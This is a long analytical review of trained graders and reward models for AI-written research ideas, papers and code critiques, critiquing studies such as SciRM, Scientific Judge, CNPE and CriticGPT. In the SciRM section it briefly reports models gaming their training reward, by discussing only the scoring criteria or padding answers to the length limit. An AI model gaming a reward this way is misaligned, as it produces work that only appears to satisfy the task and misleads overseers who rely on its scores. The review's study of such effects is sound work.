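Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An early checkpoint has learned too little, and a late one may have started to memorise the training pairs. Developers choose a checkpoint by comparing accuracy on a validation set, a third group of pairs kept out of both training and the final test. If they choose on the test set, they will tend to pick one that did well on those pairs by chance.

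Bao and colleagues compared their five candidate language models on test accuracy. Qwen3-14B settled at about 61.0%, Qwen3-32B at 60.4% and Llama-3.1-8B at 58.5%. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy typically varies by about 0.7 points by chance, so choosing between the two Qwen models on test accuracy can't have inflated the results much. Qwen3-14B also ran on cheaper hardware.

Trying many settings carries a greater risk. Bao and colleagues tested 80 combinations of margin weight and learning rate (the size of each change to the network's weights), using a separate validation set. But they report a different best setting for each field "in the testing process", which may mean they chose these settings on test data. The best learning rate for biology and medicine isn't among those in the search they describe, so they must have done further tuning.

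If a developer tests 80 equally good settings on 1,000 pairs each, chance typically moves each setting's measured accuracy by 1.5 points. If those errors were independent, the highest-scoring setting would, by a rough calculation, appear almost 4 points better than it is. In practice, all the settings are tested on the same pairs, so their errors are similar and the overstatement is smaller.

### One overall score or one per quality

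Separate scores let users apply their own priorities. A funder looking for daring ideas could give novelty more weight than a laboratory that can run only one experiment would. A single overall score is simpler to use, but it already reflects the raters' priorities. Bao and colleagues trained their grader on the three separate qualities and not on scientists' willingness to study an idea, so anyone who wants one ranking from it has to choose the weights.

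Training one grader on three qualities at once reduced accuracy only slightly. In each of four fields, Bao and colleagues compared this joint grader with graders trained on a single quality. The single-quality graders were more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons. Across all twelve, they averaged 63.3% and the joint grader averaged 63.2%.

Using one quality as a stand-in for another can lead to worse choices. In medicine, the grader trained only on novelty chose the more feasible hypothesis in 41% of pairs and the more probable one in 44%. Both figures are below the 50% expected by chance, so selecting ideas by this score would tend to favour less practical ones. If the three qualities were relatively independent, as Bao and colleagues describe them, these figures would be near 50%. The grader trained only on probability chose the more novel hypothesis in 62% of biology pairs, which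 fits neither independence nor scientists' tendency to see familiar ideas as more probable.

### One field or all of them

A grader for one field can learn that field's standards, while a general grader has more examples to learn from. Bao and colleagues trained both kinds and tested them on the same fields. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the field's own grader scored than the general one.

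| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +5.5 | +5.4 | +2.9 |
| Social science | +1.5 | 0.0 | +3.2 |
| Medicine | +4.3 | −6.4 | −2.9 |
| Chemistry | −2.8 | −11.6 | −5.6 |

They attribute the pattern to the amount of data, which was largest in biology and social science. That is plausible, especially for chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the preprints. But they trained every grader in this comparison with a margin weight of 1, which they found worked best for biology and social science but poorly for medicine and chemistry. Graders for those two fields might have done better with their own best settings. The chemistry results are also uncertain because the test sets were small. With 300 pairs, chance alone typically shifts accuracy by about three points.

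The general grader is the safer choice for a field with few ratings. A developer could also train a grader on all fields first and then continue training it on the target field.

### Whether the scores need to be Bradley-Terry scores

The Bradley-Terry loss fits probabilities, but choosing the best of several outputs requires only the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model therefore needs only order consistency, meaning it ranks any two outputs in order of their true quality. For example, if three code reviews have true qualities of 1, 2 and 3, a grader that scores them 1, 4 and 9 gets the gaps wrong but still picks the best one.

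Sun and colleagues used a simpler method. They labelled each text as the winner or loser of its comparison, trained an ordinary classifier to predict that label from the text alone, and used the classifier's output as the score. A good review that lost to an excellent one counts as a loser, but if texts are paired at random, better texts will still win more often and get higher scores.

Across more than 12,000 runs in which graders had to pick the best of 500 chatbot answers, classifiers usually did better than Bradley-Terry models. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong, but fell further behind as the error rate rose towards 38%. Conference reviewers are wrong on perhaps 27% of pairs, so judgements of scientific work may well be in the range where classifiers do better.

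But in these runs an existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels, with random errors that were more common on close pairs. The same model also judged the answers that the graders picked. Random errors don't reproduce the biases that human raters share. The result is a good reason to try a classifier on expert choices about papers or code reviews, but it doesn't establish which method would work best there.

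Sun and colleagues claim that order consistency is enough for selecting from a set of samples and for contextual bandits, problems in which a system picks one option for each situation. It may not be enough when averages matter, as they often do when developers use a score to train a writing model. Suppose one model produces reports of quality 0 and 4 equally often, and another always produces reports of quality 1.5. The first has the higher average quality, 2 against 1.5. If the grader's score is the square root of quality, individual reports stay in the same order, but the average scores are 1 and 1.22, so the second model looks better.

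Developers usually pair two answers to the same question, but Sun and colleagues got better graders by pairing answers to different questions, especially when answers to the same question were similar in quality. Pairing hypotheses about different papers would also help make their scores comparable. If each pair contains two hypotheses about the same paper, adding 5 to every score for that paper doesn't change the loss, because the gaps between the scores stay the same. The loss therefore doesn't make scores for cancer hypotheses comparable with scores for voting hypotheses, as a shared pass mark requires. The reward model in these experiments could score any answer, but few people can judge both cancer biology and political science, so human raters would be hard to find.

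### Graders that reason from written criteria

A Bradley-Terry grader scores one text at a time, without an explanation. The score only predicts how the text would fare against others, and doesn't show whether it meets any particular requirement. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, are therefore only partly right to object that pairwise training prevents a model from assessing a text on its own against explicit criteria. The grader's criteria are also fixed once training ends, so a journal that changes its requirements would need new comparisons.

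Their alternative, SciRM, learns from labelled scores rather than pairs. It reads a text together with a criterion, a scoring scale and an example for each possible score, then writes out its reasoning and gives a score. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. The training data include related-work sections, labelled for whether they describe the cited papers correctly and place the new work among them, and peer-review comments, labelled for how specific, verifiable and helpful they are. There are 58,712 training examples and 6,645 test examples. For the review comments, Şahinuç and colleagues merged human labels with automatic ones.

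SciRM uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four evaluations for each example, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is 1.5 for the correct score, 0.5 for a wrong score on the scale, 0.25 for a number off the scale, and 0 for a score that isn't a number. Leaving out the score carries a penalty of 0.5. All wrong scores on the scale get the same reward, so if the correct score on a five-point scale is 5, a 4 gets no more than a 1.

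In early trials, some models tried to earn rewards by discussing only the scoring criteria, while others wrote until they reached the length limit. Şahinuç and colleagues therefore added a penalty for very short and very long answers. For example, with a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and an acceptable range of 200 to 800, an answer of 900 tokens would lose 0.25 and one of 1,000 would lose 1, because the penalty grows with the square of the excess.

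A further round of training produces SciRM-Ref. The developers remove the score from SciRM's evaluation, keep the reasoning, and ask the model to reconsider the criteria before scoring again. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong score, 0.5 for keeping a right one, −0.5 for keeping a wrong one, and −1 for changing a right score to a wrong one.

Şahinuç and colleagues then tested both versions on the kinds of work used in training and on two new tasks. One was to decide whether two summaries agreed about a paper's novelty. The other was to judge whether a revised paragraph followed an instruction and improved the original. The table gives accuracy in percent.

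| Grader | Related-work sections | Review comments | Novelty summaries (new) | Revisions (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 76 | 49 | 71 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 78 | 57 | 58 | 81 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 79 | 60 | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 83 | 59 | 74 | 80 |
| SciRM | 83 | 71 | 61 | 78 |
| SciRM-Ref | 83 | 69 | 74 | 78 |

Training clearly helped on review comments, where a small model beat two much larger OpenAI models. Part of that lead may come from learning the habits of the people or models that produced the labels. The results on new tasks are weaker. Both versions judged revisions better than their starting model did, but Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, did better than both without any special training.

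The novelty test is weak evidence. It has only 76 pairs of summaries, and the summaries agree in 56 of them. A grader that always answered "agree" would score 74%, the same as SciRM-Ref. SciRM-Ref's 13-point lead over SciRM comes to about ten pairs. On the other three tasks, the extra round of training made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

Şahinuç and colleagues also tested SciRM-Ref without written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 25 points on the novelty summaries, but by only 5 on review comments, 2 on related-work sections and 1 on revisions. This suggests that reasoning adds little on most of these tasks. However, SciRM-Ref had been trained to reason before scoring, and the reasoning was removed only at test time, so the result doesn't show that a scalar grader would do as well.

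A scalar grader is quicker than one that writes an explanation, and its fine-grained scores rarely tie. SciRM gives whole numbers on a scale of at most five points, so if it scored eight reviews of the same code, several would probably share the top score. A written explanation is more useful when a person will check the decision. Şahinuç and colleagues found that SciRM's explanations matched its final scores, although a matching explanation can still be wrong.

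### Learning the criteria from preferences

Training can also combine written criteria with human comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a new rubric for each research question. They reasoned that a general rubric misses what matters for a particular question, but that paying experts to write thousands of rubrics would be too expensive. Experts can choose between two reports more quickly than they can write a rubric.

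They collected 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports on subjects including law, business, science and health. Human reviewers and a language model first removed reports with obvious factual errors or disordered citations, and kept the best two for each question. Three people from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, then compared each pair, and the majority choice became the label. The filtering made the comparisons usefully difficult, but it gave the rubric writer little chance to learn how much an obvious factual error should count.

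Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. A separate language model, which gets no training on the preferences, rates a report from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and a program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the weighted average. Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug's safety has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main trials | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
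| Explains conflicting results | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Is easy to follow | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Report A wins narrowly. With equal weights, B would win by 0.67 to 0.57, so the model has to learn the weights as well as the criteria. The rubric gets a reward of 1 if the experts preferred A and -1 if they preferred B, regardless of the size of the lead. Lv and colleagues also gave a smaller role to a language model that rates the rubric's quality, and they penalized rubrics that a program can't read.

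The data were split by question, with a tenth held out for testing. The best rubric writer, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced rubrics that led to the experts' choice in 65.7% of test pairs. Before this training, the same model's rubrics reached 58.5%, and rubrics from the much larger GPT-5 reached 60.8%. A general human-written rubric scored 48.8%, about the same as chance. Most of the gain came from training on the experts' preferences. A version trained without the extra reward for rubric quality still reached 64.8%, about five fewer pairs out of roughly 565.

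Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit on accuracy and conclude that their model has closed most of the gap to it. But a model predicting the majority vote of three experts could score higher than 71.4%, unless experts would be either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. The limit could be as high as 92%, which would leave more room for improvement than they suggest.

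Lv and colleagues also didn't compare their rubrics with an obvious alternative, a Bradley-Terry grader trained on the same 5,651 pairs. They compared them only with prompted language models, a general rubric and other ways of producing rubrics. A Bradley-Terry grader would take much less compute to run, since they used a model with 235 billion parameters to apply their rubrics during training. If it matched the 65.7%, the main benefit of the rubrics would be that people can read and correct them.

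## How well trained graders match experts on AI-written research

Most of the evidence on how well graders match experts on AI-written research concerns ideas a few sentences long. Graders of abstracts and full papers were mostly trained on human-written work, with citation counts or conference review scores as labels. High accuracy on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another.

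### Short research ideas

Bao and colleagues tested their graders on 5,000 pairs of AI-written hypotheses. A grader is right when it gives the higher score to the hypothesis that the scientist rated higher. The table shows accuracy in percent for the graders trained on one field and for the general grader trained on all four fields.

| Test field | Grader | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
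|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Biology only | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Biology | General | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Social science | Social science only | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| Social science | General | 63 | 62 | 64 |
| Medicine | Medicine only | 67 | 60 | 66 |
| Medicine | General | 62 | 66 | 68 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry only | 60 | 48 | 62 |
| Chemistry | General | 63 | 59 | 68 |

Bao and colleagues emphasise the results of the biology and social-science graders. The highest agreement rate is 69%, so even then the grader and the scientist disagree on 31 of every 100 pairs.

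Reward models trained on people's choices between chatbot answers did much worse. Bao and colleagues tested three leading ones, which were 47% to 55% accurate on the three qualities. People's preferences among chatbot answers are evidently a poor guide to what scientists think of a hypothesis.

Simple measures of novelty were also near chance, including the share of new two-word and three-word phrases, the difference in meaning between the hypothesis and the background text, and how improbable the hypothesis's wording was under a language model. GraphEval, an existing grader of research ideas, did no better even though Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' novelty ratings, so expert ratings alone are not enough to make a good grader. GraphEval used a much smaller language model and learned from raw ratings, which include differences in how harshly scientists rate.

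### Prompted judges on the same ideas

Bao and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, first asking each to score every hypothesis separately and then asking it which of two hypotheses was better. Accuracy is again in percent.

| LLM judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 53 | 58 | 60 |
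| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct comparison | 61 | 59 | 61 |

Some figures are below 50% because the judges often gave both hypotheses the same middling score, and a tie counts as a wrong answer. For example, a judge that ties on half the pairs and picks the better hypothesis in 60% of the rest has an accuracy of 30%. Telling the judges to use the ends of the nine-point scale barely helped, increasing the spread of their scores by only 0.33 points.

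Direct comparison removes the ties, but it makes the judges' choices less stable. Their choices changed considerably when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better. A trained grader that scores each hypothesis separately can't be affected by their order.

Bao and colleagues report that their graders beat the strongest baselines by 14 percentage points on average. This matches the biology grader's average lead over the best chatbot reward model, which it beats by 20 points on novelty, 9 on feasibility and 12 on probability. It beats o4-mini's direct comparisons by 8, 3 and 6 points, or about 6 on average.

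Even that isn't a like-for-like comparison, because o4-mini judged pairs from every field. If the test pairs were spread across fields like the preprints, the general grader would average about 63% for novelty, 59% for feasibility and 65% for probability, compared with 61%, 59% and 61% for o4-mini. Training on thousands of expert ratings gave a fairly small advantage over the best prompted judge, at least with the settings used for this general grader. But o4-mini can search the web, so it may sometimes have found the preprint behind the question, which it couldn't do for a new idea.

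The judges' separate scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. A correlation of 0.35 is about as good as 61% accuracy, because it corresponds to choosing the right item in 61% of pairs if scores and ratings both follow a bell curve. It is also close to the 0.33 that Huang and Zhou found for individual ICLR reviewers, so a low correlation can reflect disagreement among experts as well as a bad judge.

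Showing a judge the scientist's own hypotheses usually helped a little. For o4-mini, it made no significant difference overall, but it made the novelty scores less accurate when the hypotheses and the search results disagreed about what was new.

The trained graders also receive the scientist's own hypotheses, so a useful baseline would be a program that always picks the idea less similar to those hypotheses as the more novel one. The novelty measures that Bao and colleagues tested all compare the idea with the background text instead. If the program scored close to 69%, the biology grader would have learned little about novelty beyond this similarity.

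### Whether the graders exceed human consistency

Bao and colleagues conclude that their graders exceed the consistency of human reviewers, which they put at 61.0%. Of the 24 accuracies in the first table, 19 are above that figure, and four of the other five are for feasibility. Some of the 19 are only slightly above it, such as the 62% for feasibility in social science. If social science supplied 9% of the test pairs, as it did of the preprints, it had about 450 pairs, and chance alone would typically move its accuracy by more than two points, so the difference between 62% and 61% could easily be due to chance.

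The larger problem is that the human figure comes from conference reviewers judging full papers. Differences in harshness between reviewers lower that figure, but they don't affect the survey pairs, because the same scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair. This makes the survey choices easier to predict.

However, the survey pairs contain only hypotheses that a scientist ranked next to each other, while the conference pairs include strong papers matched with weak ones. The published figures don't show whether this outweighs the advantage of having one rater per pair.

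The graders also had an advantage over the conference reviewers, because each grader received a scientist's own hypotheses before predicting that scientist's choices. A reviewer knew nothing about the tastes of the person whose score would be compared with theirs. In a fair comparison, a second scientist in the same field would read the first scientist's hypotheses and predict their choices on the same pairs. If the grader's predictions were more accurate, it would have beaten a human expert at the task it was trained for.

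The claim to exceed human consistency is unproven until someone runs that test. The 61.0% figure also doesn't separate the trained graders very clearly from o4-mini, which matched it on novelty and probability without training on the scientists' ratings.

### Whether one score can serve every researcher

A single score for research quality makes sense only if researchers broadly want the same things. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TIGER* by training a separate grader on each person's ratings. They took 400 research requests that people had submitted to an idea-generation service and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them. Three language models also rated the ideas, on qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and Gu and colleagues treated these models as three more "researchers".

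Gu and colleagues trained each grader on groups of five ideas instead of pairs. For each request, they converted the rater's five ratings into percentages that add up to 100 and trained the grader to reproduce those percentages with its scores. For example, ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 give the first idea about 85% and the second about 12%. They trained the graders on 320 requests and compared them on the other 80.

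Each row of the table shows whose preferences the graders had to predict, and each column shows whose ratings a grader learned from. Accuracy is in percent and excludes tied pairs.

| Preferences to predict | PhD 1's grader | PhD 2's grader | GPT-5.6 Terra's grader | Gemini 3.7 Flash's grader | Claude Haiku 4.5's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 77 | 75 | 67 | 60 | 54 |
| PhD 2 | 75 | 80 | 62 | 53 | 46 |
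| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67 | 60 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71 | 60 | 84 | 92 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 | 60 | 83 | 91 | 92 |

Each rater's own grader was the most accurate for that rater, but the two PhD researchers' graders were nearly interchangeable. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for PhD 1 and 5 for PhD 2 when each was matched with the other's grader. The published percentages fit totals of 529 and 489 pairs, which makes the gaps 10 and 26 pairs. The 10-pair gap could easily be chance, and although the 26-pair gap is harder to dismiss, Gu and colleagues chose the saved version of each grader partly by its accuracy on the same 80 requests, which favours each rater's own grader.

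Graders trained on language models' ratings predicted human preferences with 46% to 67% accuracy, much worse than graders trained on human ratings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the graders trained on language models' ratings also read a review of the relevant literature, while the others read only the request and the idea. Still, a developer who replaces researchers' ratings with a language model's to save money should expect a much less accurate grader.

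The close match between the two PhD researchers' graders would support using a single score if it held more widely. Two people are too few to show that, and these two may come from the team's own laboratory, as the raters in its pilot study did. The requests ranged from health and physics to law and the arts, so both researchers must have rated many ideas outside their expertise. They may have judged those ideas on general impressions, such as how specific a plan sounded, and two non-specialists can easily agree on such impressions.

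The ideas also came from five language models of very different strength, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader could do fairly well just by recognising the stronger models' style, whoever's preferences it had to predict. This may partly explain why accuracy reached 77% to 80% here but only 62% to 69% in the larger survey. Gu and colleagues could check this by testing the graders only on pairs of ideas from models of similar strength.

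The survey by Bao and colleagues shows why a shared score may be harder to defend across fields. Suppose one idea scores two points higher than another on novelty, one point lower on probability, and the same on everything else. Bao and colleagues estimate that the extra novelty raises a social scientist's willingness to study the idea by about 0.27 points and the lower probability reduces it by the same amount, so the two ideas are equally appealing. In biology, the extra novelty adds only 0.24 points and the lower probability takes away about 0.33, so the average biologist prefers the more probable idea.

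The difference is modest, but using a single score means resolving it the same way for everyone. A single score makes more sense within a group that has already agreed on its priorities.

### Abstracts and citation counts

Experts' ratings are expensive, but citation counts are available for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train a grader called Scientific Judge. They made 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers posted up to the end of 2024, matching the papers in each pair by subject area and approximate date. The paper with more citations counted as better if it led by at least 8 citations and at least 30%. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs.

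Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike a Bradley-Terry grader, it doesn't score papers individually, so ranking a set of papers takes many comparisons.

On 1,000 test pairs, the version of Scientific Judge based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model not specially trained for the task, was right 81.6% of the time. The difference of 11 pairs is too small to show that Scientific Judge is better. Scientific Judge scored higher in physics (81.2% to 77.4%) and lower in computer science (83.5% to 87.5%).

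These figures are much higher than those for research ideas, but the scoring rules differ. Tong and colleagues showed the model each pair of papers in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0%. Training raised their smallest model's score from 5.3% to 61.9%. Much of that gain probably came from learning to give the same answer in both orders, which is useful but doesn't show better scientific judgement.

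The test pairs were also unusually clear-cut. The more-cited paper had to have at least 32 more citations than the other, and at least twice as many. A pair with 12 and 5 citations, for example, wouldn't qualify. An editor choosing between two ordinary papers would often face a pair like that, and the test provides no evidence about such pairs.

Other tests rule out simple explanations for the result. Language models may have read about older papers' success during their original training, so Tong and colleagues also tested Scientific Judge on pairs of papers from 2025. It was right on 83.1% of those pairs, and on 81.4% of the pairs published after the release of the model it was built on. The team also matched papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same three months and subject area, and separately matched papers on similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12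 points in both cases, so the grader must be using more than an author's fame or a broad subject's popularity.

The results in biology were weaker. Scientific Judge got 70.6% of 160 pairs of biology preprints right, up from 65.0% before training, a gain of nine pairs. The papers in these pairs typically differed by more than 100 citations, so the choices should have been fairly easy.

### What citations measure and what they miss

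Papers with many citations have usually influenced other researchers, who may have used their methods, tested their claims or argued with them, so citations are a reasonable measure of attention and use. The paired design corrects for some obvious differences between fields and years.

The researchers whose citations supplied these labels were not comparing the two papers, and those who cited one may never have heard of the other. A popular dataset can collect more citations than a difficult proof because more people need it, and a mistaken paper can collect them from people correcting the mistake. A careful study in a small field may get few because few people work there. The labels are therefore not human rankings of quality, and Scientific Judge is better understood as a model that predicts citations.

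In an example published by Tong and colleagues, Scientific Judge had to choose between a paper on a training algorithm and one on generating training data. It correctly picked the algorithm paper after reasoning about publication dates, the relevance of the topics, and how quickly data-generation methods go out of date. These are sensible reasons to expect more citations, but they don't show whether either paper's claims are well supported.

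Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive in the future, but their labels use the counts available so far. A paper from late 2024 had only about a year to collect citations before they assembled the training data. They acknowledge that some important papers attract little notice at first. A grader trained on early counts will learn to undervalue such papers, which may include the most original ones.

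Scientific Judge matched conference reviewers well in one test, but the papers in each pair typically had very different review scores. It chose the higher-scored paper in 88.5% of 611 pairs from ICLR. To make these pairs, Tong and colleagues dropped papers whose reviewers were unsure or strongly disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest by score. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, about the difference between an 8 and a 2. The untrained model already got 76.8% of these pairs right.

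Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of Scientific Judge as a reward model for an idea generator. The judge was trained on published papers, and its accuracy on those doesn't establish how well it judges AI-written ideas, which are a different kind of text and have no citations to check its choices against. Testing it on the scientists' ratings from the survey would be a good start, because those ratings cover AI-written ideas and come from people who know the subject.

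### Full papers

Review scores provide labels for full papers, but their meaning can change between conferences and years. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a grader, CNPE, to compare papers instead of predicting each score. They used pairs of ICLR submissions whose average review scores differed enough to make the better paper fairly clear. Some pairs were on similar topics, to teach fine distinctions, and others were random.

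CNPE first learned from examples of reasoning that another language model wrote from the papers' titles and abstracts. Training then rewarded it for choosing the paper with the higher average review score. To rank a set of papers, it compares a sample of pairs and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into a score for each paper. Sampling saves a lot of work, since 634 papers form about 200,000 pairs.

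The table compares CNPE with other systems on submissions to ICLR 2025. The top-20 score is close to 1 when a system ranks the best papers in its first 20 places.

| System | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Correct acceptance decisions | Top-20 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNPE-7B | Trained to compare papers | 64.5% | 71.9% | 0.71 |
| DeepReview-14B | Trained to score single papers | 64.2% | 68.5% | 0.15 |
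| AI Scientist with GPT | Prompted to score single papers | 60.5% | 69.7% | 0.46 |
| PairReview with three different models | Prompted to compare papers | 58–61% | 62–64% | 0.27–0.35 |
| NAIP | Trained to predict impact from abstracts | 55.9% | 60.3% | 0.14 |

Zheng and colleagues report that CNPE improves on DeepReview by a relative 21.8% on average. Over half of that comes from the top-20 score, and the average improvement on the other seven measures is about 10%. The two systems have nearly equal pairwise accuracy. Training on comparisons seems to have helped CNPE find the very best papers without making it much better at ordering the rest. However, a score based on 20 places can change a lot when a few papers move.

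PairReview appears to be the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It prompts a general language model, not trained for the task, to compare many pairs of papers, then combines the answers into a ranking. Its accuracy of 58% to 61% is clearly above chance but below that of both systems trained on reviews. Prompting for comparisons also wasn't consistently better than prompting for scores. With GPT, PairReview reached 59.3%, slightly below the 60.5% of the AI Scientist reviewer, which scores papers one at a time.

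Based on Huang and Zhou's figures for human reviewers at the same conference, and assuming a bell curve, one extra reviewer would predict which of two papers had the higher average score from four other reviewers about 65% of the time. A perfect grader would be right about 80% of the time, because those averages are noisy. CNPE, at 64.5%, and DeepReview are therefore roughly as good as one more reviewer at predicting the panel's scores, but well short of the 80% limit.

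This comparison also makes Scientific Judge's 88.5% accuracy less impressive. It exceeds the 80% limit for ordinary ICLR papers only because the test used papers at opposite ends of the scale and left out those on which reviewers disagreed strongly. NAIP, which also predicts impact from abstracts, reached only 55.9% on the ordinary mix of submissions. Accuracy figures for graders of papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how the researchers chose the pairs.

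A grader that predicts reviewers' scores will also learn their biases. Zheng and colleagues, citing Zhang's study, warn that systems that imitate peer review may favour predictable or mediocre work. The same concern applies to CNPE, because its rewards come from reviewers' average scores. Comparing papers avoids the problem that a 6 can mean different things at different conferences, but it doesn't help if reviewers at both undervalue unusual work.

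Zheng and colleagues report that CNPE also worked well on papers from five other conferences in 2025. All five were in machine learning or language processing, so this doesn't show whether CNPE would work on papers about clinical trials or chemistry.

None of these paper-ranking results comes from a test on papers known to be AI-written. A grader that learned from human papers may rely on signs of quality that are useful only for human work. For example, clear writing and a thorough account of earlier research take a person time, so they may accompany careful experiments. A language model can produce both in minutes, even if the experiments are poor, so the grader could give a weak AI-written paper a high score.

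The closest evidence on longer AI-written work comes from Lv and colleagues, whose trained rubrics matched experts' choices between research reports 65.7% of the time. However, they did not test a Bradley-Terry grader. Testing one on full AI-written papers would require experts to compare such papers in their own fields, with at least two experts reading each pair.

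## How well trained graders match human judgement of code reviews

Unlike developers who train graders of research ideas, those who train graders of code reviews can put a known bug into a program and tell the raters what it is, so the raters know what to look for in each review. OpenAI built CriticGPT this way in 2024, using a preference model trained on contractors' rankings. Most later graders of code reviews learned from other evidence, such as what programmers did after a review or how another AI model scored it, so their results are less informative about preference models.

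### How OpenAI collected the comparisons

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) started with ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and kept those in which at least half the lines were Python. Contractors added a subtle bug to an answer, then described it as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the edit replaced several separate empty lists with several references to the same list, so a change to one would appear in all of them.

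The contractors could run an AI critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't always meet this condition, but asking for it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or an invented bug. Last, the contractor rated how good each critique was compared with the others. OpenAI told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, and the reward model learned to predict their overall rankings. Its predictions therefore reflect OpenAI's instructions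 as well as the contractors' own opinions, as with a grader trained on the choices of Nvidia's raters.

Each ranking of four critiques gives six pairs. The published token counts imply about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones, or nearly 80,000 pairs before dropping ties. Half of those pairs compare neighbours in a ranking, and the other half follow from those comparisons.

Contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, much as the scientists in the survey by Bao and colleagues favoured ideas that resembled their own. In the final evaluation, OpenAI made sure no contractor rated their own work. But in the training comparisons on altered code, one critique in four was the rater's own.

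### How far the raters agreed

Contractors often disagreed with each other about which of two critiques was better. They disagreed most on low-rated ChatGPT answers taken straight from the company's training data, where they had no reference bug. They agreed much more on code with an inserted bug whose description they could read. They also agreed more about whether a critique had caught the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

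When a contractor rated two critiques equally, McAleese and colleagues broke the tie at random. This pulls the measured agreement towards 50%, so the measurement may understate how much the contractors agreed.

The description of the bug probably explains only part of the higher agreement. Inserted bugs were also more severe, on average, than the bugs people had found in ordinary answers, and raters can choose between two critiques more easily when one has missed a serious bug. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by showing the description to only half of the raters who judged critiques of the same altered code.

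A shared description can also bias all the raters in the same way. Suppose one critique finds the bug OpenAI inserted, and another finds a more dangerous bug that was already in ChatGPT's answer. Raters who have just read about the inserted bug may all choose the first critique. Their agreement would be high, but the reward model would learn to give higher scores to critiques that find the inserted bug. The question about other severe problems reduces this risk only if the raters can recognise those problems.

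Without the later search step, the trained critic CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues found that this version had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

Even so, inserting bugs seems to have been worthwhile. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that low agreement among the raters produced a worse reward model. But removing the altered code also removed more than half of the answers and many of the most serious bugs, either of which could have hurt the critic. GPT-4 scored this experiment by imitating the human ratings, so there is no direct evidence that people would have seen as large a difference.

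### Which critiques people preferred

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on natural bugs using programming tasks where an earlier rater had given ChatGPT's answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The win rates count a tie as half a win. The ranges here are wider than the published ones, which are only 69% confidence intervals.

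| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate of the first | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| A person using CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57–69% |

The 63% figure in OpenAI's announcement is for the comparison with ChatGPT, but the same figure in the paper's abstract is for the comparison with people.

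For code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers' critiques were preferred less often mainly because they included fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because the reviewers didn't know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard. They also think some programmers could still write better critiques than the models.

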